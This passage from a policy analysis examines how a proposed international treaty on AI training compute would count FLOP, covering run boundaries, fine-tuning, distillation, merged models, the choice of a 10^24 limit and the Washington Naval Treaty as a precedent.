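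The European Commission states its six-operations formula in terms of total parameters, which is correct for the dense models it is meant for. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a dense model, the formula would give a count well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, when the correct count is a third of that threshold.

Erben and colleagues' formula for models with some parameters frozen, meaning that training leaves them unchanged, is easy to misread in a similar way. It counts four operations for every parameter and two more for each "active" one. Here "active" has to mean "not frozen", but a few lines earlier it meant "used for this token". An inspector who applied the earlier meaning would get 4 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, twelve times the correct figure.

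### Which work belongs to the run?

Developers do a lot of computing outside the final training run. They run hyperparameter searches, which test settings such as the learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters). They also abandon some attempts, use models to write training text, and train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Existing rules differ on whether much of this work counts.

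| Work | Scher and colleagues | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter searches | Large ones count as training runs | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded | Excluded if discarded |
| Abandoned attempts | Each is a run in itself | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded | Excluded |
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed | Counted, unless the data is public | Excluded if other models could reuse it | Not addressed |
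| Training a reward model | A run in itself | Excluded | Excluded, unless it learns alongside the main model | Not addressed |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not addressed | Excluded | Not addressed | Excluded |

The older treaty text does not settle which operations count. Miotti and Wasil base the limit on the compute "required to develop" a system, but define compute to include what is used to validate, deploy and run it.

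Whether a hyperparameter search counts as one training run or many can determine whether it is legal. Suppose a laboratory tries 200 settings at 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. Every trial is below MIRI's monitoring threshold, so the trials would need no approval if counted separately. But Scher and colleagues list a large search as a kind of training run. Counted as one run, the search uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and is illegal, even though none of the resulting models is large.

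The compute used to generate synthetic data can also push a training run over the limit. Under the European Commission's rule, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because choosing the ten required generating the rest. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt, since developers can't tell it apart from other public text. In a ban, this exemption would be a loophole, because a developer could publish its own synthetic data and leave the compute used to generate it out of the count.

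Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The second criterion is needed for systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. Its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would have left out more than 99 per cent of the computation. Reinforcement learning for language models has the same structure, because the model generates many attempts before it learns from them.

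They would also let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if these add up to less than 20 per cent of the total. That is reasonable for a reporting duty, where thresholds are rough anyway. A treaty that combined this exemption with the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error could let a run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP be counted as 10^24.

Narrow rules also become less accurate as training changes. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) argues that standard accounting leaves out work that now drives capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, wrote it with policy staff at Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Since then, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 has taken compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, though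 Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The usual counts leave out the compute a teacher model uses in distillation. They also leave out the compute behind reward models, which OpenAI's researchers partly credited for their gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Better accounting can fix these omissions, but some operations would still improve a model more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the same compute spent on more pre-training would have changed the score very little. This comparison assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which it hasn't confirmed, and o1 also spent longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics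 competition from 10 to 71 per cent and used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, so growth that fast couldn't last long. Scher and colleagues partly allow for the difference by setting the post-training limit at 10^23 FLOP. This in effect treats each post-training operation as ten times as significant as a pre-training one, though nobody has measured whether ten is the right factor.

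Epoch AI's remaining objection is that tools such as web search and coding software make a finished model more capable without further training. No method of counting the operations in a training run could capture that gain. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI still considers compute a useful first filter.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes the broadest count, which would include all the compute a project uses. This suits a ban better than it suits a reporting duty. The chip count includes everything that ran on the chips but can't separate training from other work, so inspectors would have to trust the developer's account of any work that was excluded. The drawback is that testing a model for danger would use up part of the developer's allowance. Negotiators could exempt such tests if developers ran them on separate chips.

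### What an annex would have to specify

MIRI accepts that its thresholds still need a precise method of counting, and its draft leaves much of the technical detail to annexes. For two inspectors to get the same number from the same records, an annex would need at least the following:

- **The unit.** Every addition or multiplication counts as one operation in any number format, including whole numbers. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step, and an inspector who counted that as one operation would halve the total.
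- **The design formula.** It must define "active" parameters, cover the router and frozen parameters, and state when long texts require the detailed calculation.
- **The chip formula.** Inspectors need an agreed peak speed for each chip in each format, and a measure of utilisation that doesn't depend on the design count.
- **The boundaries of a run.** The annex must state when a run starts and ends, whether a search is one run or many, and how to treat abandoned attempts, synthetic data, reward models and repeated calculations.
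- **Disagreements and errors.** If the totals differ, the higher one could apply until the developer explains the gap. Any margin of error should count against a developer close to the limit, because otherwise the margin simply becomes a higher limit.

The annex should also include complete worked examples, with at least one mixture-of-experts model trained in 8 bits. The European Commission works through eight small models, but it uses only one method for each, so none shows what to do when the two methods give different totals.

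## How would fine-tuning, repeated runs and distillation be counted?

A treaty that limits training compute has to state whether the limit applies to a run, a model, a family of related models or everything a developer trains. Otherwise, two inspectors could agree on the FLOP in every run and still disagree about whether a model is legal, because few models come from a single run. A company pre-trains a model, teaches it to follow instructions, puts it through reinforcement learning and may train it again on newer text a few months later. If the company publishes the weights, other people will fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

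Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a base model with 7 × 10^23 FLOP and then uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP on each of eight specialised versions, for fields such as medicine, law and translation. In the same year it trains an unrelated weather model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

- The largest run took 7 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Each specialised model took 7.5 × 10^23, counting the base it shares with the others.
- The family took 1.1 × 10^24.
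- The laboratory used 1.5 × 10^24 in all.

With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the laboratory has broken the law only if the limit applies to model families or to developers. No model it owns took more than 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP in total to train, and making seven more specialised versions doesn't make the first one more capable. A limit on each model therefore most closely matches what the drafters fear. A limit on families would also become unworkable once somebody published the base model, because every stranger's fine-tuning would count towards the limit shared by everyone else using that model.

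### MIRI's limits apply to each run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by a search or learning method. They list pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples, which suggests that each stage is a separate run. Pre-training is the run that first sets the parameters from large datasets, before anyone adapts the model to a task or field, and it includes any reinforcement learning done before that adaptation. Post-training is any run after pre-training. It also includes any training of a model that predates the agreement, even if the developer only continues pre-training.

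Article IV limits each run to 10^24 FLOP in general and 10^23 for post-training. Neither it nor the definitions in Article II add successive runs together, and the earlier version on If Anyone Builds It also limits each run separately. However, a note to Article II describes the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", so the drafters may have meant to limit the sum. A commentary can help to interpret an unclear treaty, but relying on this one to supply a rule that the articles leave out would be risky. The older treaty text by Miotti and Wasil better supports counting the sum, since the compute "required to develop" a fine-tuned model would naturally include the compute used to train its base model.

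The two readings give different answers for quite ordinary projects. Take a new model that uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP in pre-training, followed by five post-training runs of 6 × 10^22 each:

8 × 10^23 + 5 × (6 × 10^22) = 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Every run is under its own limit, so the model is legal under Article IV as written. Under a cumulative count, the developer would have to stop after the third post-training run, at 9.8 × 10^23, because the fourth would cross 10^24. As written, Article IV would also allow ten more runs of the same size after the fifth, which would bring the total to 1.7 × 10^24.

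Inspectors would still have some control, because each of the five post-training runs is above the monitoring threshold and needs their approval. The American or the Chinese inspector could refuse the fourth because of the running total. But a government that relied on its inspectors' discretion could be strict with a rival's laboratories and lenient with its own, and a numerical limit is supposed to prevent quarrels over such uneven treatment. The inspectors' total might also be too low, because developers don't have to report runs below 10^22.

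### Models that start above the limit

A simple cumulative count has the opposite problem with older models. An open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, about as much as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, would already be at five times the limit, so any further training would be illegal. Fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on ten million tokens, perhaps so that a clinic can draft letters in its own format, takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of DeepSeek-V3's original pre-training. Banning such fine-tuning would achieve very little, since the clinic and everyone else could still use the unmodified model.

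Scher and colleagues propose the separate post-training limit for this reason. They think governments can still prevent large modifications to models even when they can't stop people from using them. The limit counts only the compute used in the new run. For DeepSeek-V3, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 450 billion more tokens, or 3 per cent of the text in its pre-training, so the limit wouldn't affect the clinic.

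This limit also applies to each run, however, so a developer could train an old model up to it repeatedly. Negotiators could fix that by setting an old model's count to zero on the day the agreement takes effect and counting all later training towards a single limit of 10^23 FLOP. They would also need a rule for models that are partly trained on that day. If a partly trained model is "an AI created before this Agreement", its developer has only 10^23 FLOP left to finish it. If it isn't, the remaining training is ordinary pre-training, and it is unclear from the text whether the operations already performed count towards the 10^24 FLOP limit.

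### How much does post-training add?

Evidence since 2024 suggests that the gap between a per-run limit and a cumulative one matters, because post-training is no longer the minor step it was for DeepSeek-V3 that year. By Epoch AI's figures, R1-Zero's large gain in the mathematics competition took about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a fifth of the compute DeepSeek had used to pre-train its base model, V3. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, using the same compute for more pre-training would have cut the model's prediction error by only about 1 per cent. Prediction error and competition scores are on different scales, so the two gains can't be compared directly, but the contrast is large.

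MIRI's agreement would forbid R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as a single run, since it used more than six times the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. If every step had used the same amount of compute, the limit would have covered roughly the first 1,200 of its 8,000 steps. Seven runs just under the limit would together match the compute of the full run. It is unknown whether seven separate runs would have produced as good a model, but reinforcement learning builds on what the model can already do, so there is no obvious reason why pausing between stages would waste the earlier training.

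Models with similar pre-training can differ in capability, as figures from Anthropic show. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on an article by Kaplan, lists several models' pre-training loss and their scores on an index of overall capability. Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

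These comparisons don't include the amount of compute used in later training, so they show large gains but not gains per FLOP. Some of the difference comes from the longer reasoning that o1 and o3 do before answering. Still, an inspector who looked only at pre-training would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

Overall progress at the frontier is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. The speed-up began in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing alone can't establish the cause, because developers changed many other things in those years.

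Post-training has also taken a growing share of the compute, from under 0.2 per cent of the total for DeepSeek-V3 to about a sixth for R1-Zero, which had the same base model. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that reasoning training could soon make up most of the compute behind a frontier model, since pre-training compute was growing only four- or fivefold a year. The public figures for 2026 are less helpful. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of the year's Claude models includes post-training, but post-training's share can't be worked out from a combined total.

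A treaty that counted only pre-training compute would encourage developers to move compute to later stages of training. According to oaoage, Anthropic raises the same objection to limits based on pre-training loss and warns that a shift towards reinforcement learning could be more dangerous. A per-run limit creates a similar but weaker incentive, because it rewards developers for splitting post-training into more stages.

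### Four possible rules

Drafters can limit the compute used in each run, keep a cumulative count for each model, give every developer a yearly budget, or limit a modification to some fraction of the original model's compute.

| Rule | What it covers | Harmless work it catches | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | Any single large run | Large runs for narrow purposes, such as weather forecasting | The FLOP of each run, kept by whoever carries it out |
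| Cumulative count | All the training behind a model, whoever did it | Updates and repairs to a model near the limit; any fine-tuning of older large models, unless exempt | A history of every earlier run, passed on with the model |
| Yearly budget per developer | Everything one developer trains in a year | Many small models at one university or company | Total chip use, and a list of who belongs to which developer |
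| Fraction of the original's compute | Heavy modification of an existing model | Thorough retraining of small models | The compute of both the original and the modification |

#### The cumulative count

California already uses a cumulative count. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Taken alone, the rule could place duties on a small firm that made a minor change to another company's large model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most of the law's requirements don't apply to such a firm, because they cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A treaty against superintelligence can't use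 that exemption, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, set a second threshold instead. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, while a lighter modification would have produced only a "covered model derivative". This resembles MIRI's separate post-training limit. In a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, "post-training modification" also included removing a model's safeguards or giving it access to tools. Those changes can matter a great deal but may involve no training, so a treaty would have to regulate them by means other than a limit on FLOP.

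The main difficulty with a cumulative count is keeping a record of earlier training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run. Someone who downloads a model often cannot find out how much compute was used before or after that run. For new models, the treaty could require each developer to pass on a certificate listing every earlier run, including runs too small to need approval. For older models, the missing history doesn't matter because their count is reset to zero.

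The developer of a new model trained with 9.99 × 10^23 FLOP couldn't legally fix a security flaw by training it further. A small compute reserve for repairs would solve this. DeepSeek-V3's whole post-training took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so a single reserve of 10^22 FLOP per model would be generous. The reserve would have to last for the model's lifetime, since a fresh one for every repair would bring back the problem of repeated runs.

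#### The yearly budget

With a yearly compute budget for each developer, nobody would have to decide which model a calculation belongs to, but none of the draft treaties includes one. Companies would need to record how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measurements of that division and includes a first set from inside the company.

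A budget doesn't suit a ban as its only limit, though. With a budget of 10^24 FLOP a year, a developer could start a run of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in July, finish it the following June and stay within the budget both years. Two companies could also train the same model one after the other, each using its own budget. A university where 200 students each trained a small model with 10^22 FLOP would use twice its budget. A budget could supplement a limit on models by slowing a developer's research as a whole. The treaty would then need a firm definition of a developer that covers subsidiaries, joint ventures and state laboratories.

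#### A fraction of the original

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The argument for a proportional threshold is that training on the same data takes more compute with a bigger model, because every token passes through more parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore be stricter for companies modifying large models than for those modifying small ones.

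In a ban, this reasoning would have the odd effect of allowing the most compute for modifying the most capable models. A third of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is 1.7 × 10^24, so the owner of the older open-weight model in the earlier example could modify it with more compute than MIRI would allow for a whole new model. The owner of a model trained with 10^22 FLOP would have to stop at 3.3 × 10^21.

One third is also a high threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, since most fine-tuning falls below it and fine-tuners avoid the paperwork. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only a fifth of its base model's compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that open-weight models have changed materially after fine-tuning that used far less than a third. It gives no measurements,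 so R1-Zero is the better evidence. A smaller fraction would catch such cases, but the compute allowed for fine-tuning would still grow with the size of the original model.

The cumulative count fits the purpose of a ban best of the four, provided that negotiators add the reset for older models and the reserve for repairs. A lower sub-limit on post-training should stay and apply to the sum of a model's post-training runs. Otherwise a developer could use 5 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and another 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, close to the amount used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, without exceeding 10^24. With a sub-limit of 10^23 on the sum, the first worked example would exceed the limit at its second post-training run. Negotiators who thought that too strict could raise the sub-limit, which is better than leaving the number of runs unlimited.

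### Whose compute is it?

A cumulative count needs a rule for which earlier work belongs to which model. Continued pre-training is the simplest case. A developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, waits three months, then uses another 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train it on more general text. If this is one interrupted pre-training run, the total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP is legal under MIRI's draft. If the second part is "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", it uses three times the post-training limit, even though the total compute and the finished model are the same. A treaty could avoid this dispute by adding both parts to the same total and defining post-training by what the model learns from, so that further text prediction on general data always counts as pre-training.

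The question may come up constantly. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both pre-train existing models further and release the results under new version numbers. This is an outsider's inference from the published loss curves. If it is right, a new product name is weak evidence that a model was trained from scratch, and any compute figure for the product depends on whether the developer included the compute used to train its predecessor. The European Commission sensibly treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model throughout its life.

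#### Merged models

Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. The European Commission requires developers to add up the training compute behind all the merged models. Scher and colleagues don't mention merging, and simple averaging probably isn't a training run under their definition, because it involves no search or learning.

When two models are merged, adding their training totals can count the same work twice. Suppose both were built on a base that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and each then had 10^23 FLOP of post-training. Each has a total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the merged model would appear to have used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal, although only 7 × 10^23 FLOP of distinct training went into it. A treaty should count every earlier run once, however many times it appears in a model's ancestry. This requires a list of the runs, because the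 totals on the models' certificates don't show which runs overlap.

#### Distillation

Distillation is harder to count because the new model, called the student, inherits no parameters from its teacher. Epoch AI identifies three amounts of compute that a regulator might count: the student's training, the teacher's work in producing outputs for it, and the teacher's own training. For example, a student with 8 billion parameters might learn from DeepSeek-V3's predictions over 2 trillion tokens. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and making a prediction takes two.

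- The student's training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.
- The teacher's predictions take 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^23.
- The teacher's own training took 3.3 × 10^24.

The student's total is therefore about 10^23, 2.4 × 10^23 or 3.5 × 10^24, and only the last breaks a limit of 10^24.

Leaving out the teacher's training makes the student appear to have needed much less compute than it did. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute. Including the teacher's training would mean counting it a hundred times for a teacher with a hundred students. It would also make it illegal to distil any of the 50 to 100 existing models above 10^24, even to make a small assistant for a phone. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students doesn't work either, because each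 student's share would shrink whenever another one appeared.

Researchers have similar trouble deciding how much compute to count for distillation. In one of several scenarios, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) counts the teacher model's training but not the compute used to generate its outputs, because the developer stores those outputs and reuses them for enough student models. That is reasonable for a developer comparing ways to build several models, but a treaty can't make the legality of the first student depend on how many others the developer plans to make.

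The European Commission does not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, even when a company distils its own model. This seems hard to reconcile with its rule that whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run remains the same model. If the student is legally the same model as its teacher, the teacher's compute should presumably count too. A treaty would need to specify whether it does.

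Who keeps the records depends on who owns the teacher. If a company buys answers from a competitor's model, the teacher runs on the competitor's chips, and the student's developer may know only how many tokens it paid for. An industry submission to the EU's rule-making, listed in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, objects that nobody can isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic part of a dataset. The submission sought lighter duties, but its objection has some merit for data collected years earlier from many places. The objection is weaker for outputs ordered for a particular student, because the developer can log each order.

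Even with perfect records, a compute threshold would miss some distillation because it uses so little compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 samples, of which 600,000 included worked reasoning, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). At a generous 10,000 tokens per sample, training a 70-billion-parameter model on all of them would take about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of MIRI's monitoring threshold.

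For distillation, then, it makes more sense to regulate the choice of teacher than to keep adjusting the compute total. MIRI's draft partly provides for this with its list of approved techniques, which the Technical Body could use to permit distillation from some teachers and exclude others. The list doesn't apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP. To cover those, the treaty could require approval for anyone who deliberately trains on the outputs of a model above the prohibition threshold, whatever the size of the student. Limiting the rule to deliberate training would protect people whose web text happens to contain a chatbot's answers. Standing permission to distil models that were already public when the agreement took effect would exempt most harmless projects. The approval rule would then apply mainly to students of the large models that the Technical Body allows under its carve-outs. Without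 the rule, the abilities of those large models could spread to models that nobody had approved.

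## How would negotiators choose a fixed number?

Once negotiators have agreed how to count operations, they have to decide how many to allow. Nobody can measure the right limit, because nobody has trained a superintelligence. MIRI calls 10^24 FLOP its current best guess and expects negotiators to revisit it. Most of MIRI's reasoning would still apply if they chose a much higher number.

### How MIRI reached 10^24

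MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantially higher risk of catastrophe, so the ideal limit would be just below the compute at which models become dangerous. MIRI worries most about superintelligence and AI that can do AI research by itself. If many people had the latter, inspectors would find it much harder to enforce a ban on research.

Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, so a forecaster who uses them to choose a compute threshold also has to link loss to real abilities. MIRI mentions two ways to attempt this. One is to find the loss at which a model's writing would become indistinguishable from a person's. The other is to link loss or compute to benchmark scores, which helps only if the benchmark measures something that matters outside the test.

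Scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, but developers keep improving both. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a treaty froze both. Negotiators would therefore have to choose the first number before the freeze, when they would have the least information.

MIRI judged in 2025 that frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. By then, AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Frontier models have become much more capable since. On Anthropic's internal capability index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 140.5. By late 2026, the company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 and an unreleased one scored 186.3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*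 (2026), a Chinese news report.

MIRI also allows for delay, since it imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after drafting. By the older estimate it cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the treaty's first day would match a 2025 run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That range includes the two models MIRI uses for comparison, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A limit that seemed too low in 2025 to train such models would, by the time it applied, allow developers to train equally capable ones. Scher and colleagues took the compute figures from Epoch AI's 2025 data, when both models were close to the frontier. They estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, based on October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chips and assuming 8-bit arithmetic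 at 50 per cent utilisation. With 16-bit arithmetic the cost would roughly double.

Finally, negotiators would need to consider that a limit set too low can be raised later, while one set too high may allow somebody to train a dangerous model. A ban on training would then no longer be enough, because anyone with a copy could run the model. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would also have to control inference, which requires more invasive measures. If the model could do AI research, it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

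This is a good case for a limit below the frontier, but it would support 5 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 just as well as 10^24.

### Preventing superintelligence or freezing progress

A treaty could aim to prevent superintelligence or to prevent any model better than today's. The first aim calls for a limit below the danger level, which is unknown and may be far above the current frontier.

The second aim allows a rough calculation. Suppose the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train and better algorithms cut the compute needed to match it to a ninth before the treaty starts. Matching it would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit would have to be below that.

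MIRI gives the example of somebody worried about job losses, to whom even a slightly better model could matter a great deal. MIRI itself wants to prevent superintelligence, but because it can't say how far off the danger is, it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. For now, both aims lead to a low number. If researchers found good evidence that models became dangerous only at 10^28 FLOP, MIRI would have a reason to raise the limit, but the person worried about jobs would not. Governments that had agreed on 10^24 without agreeing on the aim would then disagree about whether to raise it.

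#### A limit below the frontier

A low limit leaves room for error. It also makes cheating less attractive if people can keep using the larger models that already exist, as MIRI's draft allows. A developer who secretly trained with three times the permitted compute would probably still get a worse model than the ones already in legal use. If the limit were set at the frontier, the same violation could produce the most capable model in the world.

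MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value, and Scher and colleagues add that it would harm industry, financial markets and America's technological lead. The exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles would preserve some of the benefits, and people could keep using existing models. But the treaty would still prevent the development of general-purpose models that might have been much better at science or medicine, and nobody knows how much those would have been worth.

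Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, which they consider unacceptable. That estimate supports some kind of halt, but to choose between 10^24 and 10^25, negotiators would need to know how much of the 10 per cent comes from models trained with compute between those two limits. No survey has measured that. If the share is very small, the stricter limit may do more harm than good.

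It is also harder to persuade officials to accept a low limit. A commenter on MIRI's post on LessWrong warned that officials may dismiss a number so far below the ones in European and Californian law. The commenter suspected that legislators had chosen those numbers because they were politically feasible rather than because of any safety analysis.

#### A limit at the frontier

A limit set at the current frontier would allow only amounts of training compute that somebody has already used, and people already have experience with models trained at that scale. No developer would have to work at a smaller scale than before, and countries that are behind could catch up, which gives them a reason to sign. But this limit leaves no safety margin, because the first developer to combine the permitted compute with better algorithms would legally produce a model more capable than any before it.

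#### A limit above the frontier

A high limit keeps the benefits of the next few models and restricts only a handful of companies. It is also easier to enforce, since, as MIRI concedes, 100,000 chips doing a 10^26 FLOP training run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing a 10^24 FLOP run. Governments could probably agree on a high limit sooner, because nobody would have to stop what they were already doing. But it permits models more capable than any that exist, so it is safe only if dangerous models would need more compute than the limit allows. Someone who thinks the danger is distant and mainly wants a backstop against a sudden leap could reasonably choose it.

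### If ignorance justifies 10^24, why not 10^22?

Suppose a negotiator thinks that superintelligence needs between 10^20 and 10^28 FLOP, with each factor of ten equally likely. There is then a 75 per cent chance that 10^26 FLOP is enough, a 50 per cent chance for 10^24, and a 25 per cent chance for 10^22. Each hundredfold cut in the limit lowers the risk by another 25 percentage points, so uncertainty alone is never a reason to stop cutting.

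Negotiators would have some evidence to guide them. By mid-2025, dozens of models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none was a superintelligence. MIRI describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build one with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement, and on this evidence the gamble looks good.

New algorithms are the greater worry, and they are why the draft sets a second threshold, at 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would check that developers used only methods older than the agreement. Nobody would check training runs below 10^22, so MIRI is also accepting the risk that secret research will make superintelligence possible with that little compute. In effect, MIRI applies the argument from ignorance to 10^22, but as a threshold for inspection rather than a ban.

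The record of harmless models also supports a higher limit than MIRI proposes. Some models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP haven't been superintelligent either, so a limit of 10^25 would also look like a good bet with the same methods. MIRI's best answer is that evaluators don't really know how capable existing models are. Tests often predict real-world behaviour poorly, and testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities. This uncertainty justifies a margin, but whether it should be three times or a hundred times is a matter of judgement.

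The practical limits on setting a lower threshold are easier to state. The times below assume that H100 chips run at their full 16-bit speed. Typical 16-bit training would take two or three times as long.

| Limit (FLOP) | One H100 | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 28 hours | Under 2 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^22 | 4 months | 1 week | 3 hours |
| 10^24 | 32 years | 2 years | 12 days |
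| 10^26 | 3,200 years | 200 years | 3 years |

A hidden group of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites, would need two years to break a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI thinks such an unusually long run might attract notice. The same group would need only a week to break a ban at 10^22. To enforce the lower ban, governments would have to find and monitor much smaller groups of chips, and MIRI already doubts that they could reliably monitor groups of 16. Even under the current draft, the owner of 16 undeclared chips could pass the monitoring threshold within weeks and not report it.

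A ban at 10^22 would also affect far more people. At MIRI's 2025 prices, such a run costs about $10,000, which a keen amateur or a small university department can afford. MIRI chose 10^22 as its monitoring threshold partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident. It also doesn't want the rules to interfere with non-AI computing. A supercomputer running a climate simulation at 10^18 operations per second would reach 10^22 operations in under three hours. The simulation would remain legal because the limit covers only training, but a lower limit would require inspectors to examine more machines to find out what they had been doing.

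Another commenter on MIRI's post thinks superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter argues that any plan should avoid needing to. This is a serious objection to relying on compute alone. If the danger begins below the lowest limit governments can enforce, limits of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP are equally useless, and protection has to come from preventing people from discovering the necessary algorithms. MIRI's draft restricts research partly for this reason.

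Despite this objection, an enforceable limit would still be useful. The 10^20 figure is a possibility rather than an estimate, and the limit helps if superintelligence needs more compute than it allows. Enforceability is therefore the better argument for stopping at 10^24. Not knowing how much compute superintelligence needs is a reason to set the limit lower, but a ban much below 10^24 would be mostly unenforceable.

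### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for a cap below existing levels. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers and the size of each new ship. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 of these ships, finished or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The final list differed in detail, but the navies scrapped dozens of ships.

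The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons but let Britain keep HMS Hood, which already displaced more than 41,000. MIRI's draft similarly lets people keep using existing models that exceed its training limit.

The negotiators also had to settle how to weigh a ship, because navies had used different conventions, especially about how much fuel to include. The treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. It also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to cross oceans. What counts as part of a training run could favour particular countries in the same way.

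The cap on battleships largely held. The five navies started no new ones in the 1920s, except for two that the treaty allowed Britain to build. But the limit on cruisers, set just above the frontier, became a target. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, slightly above the largest British cruisers of the time, and didn't limit their number. All five navies were soon building cruisers close to the maximum size, and some Japanese ones exceeded it by about a tenth.

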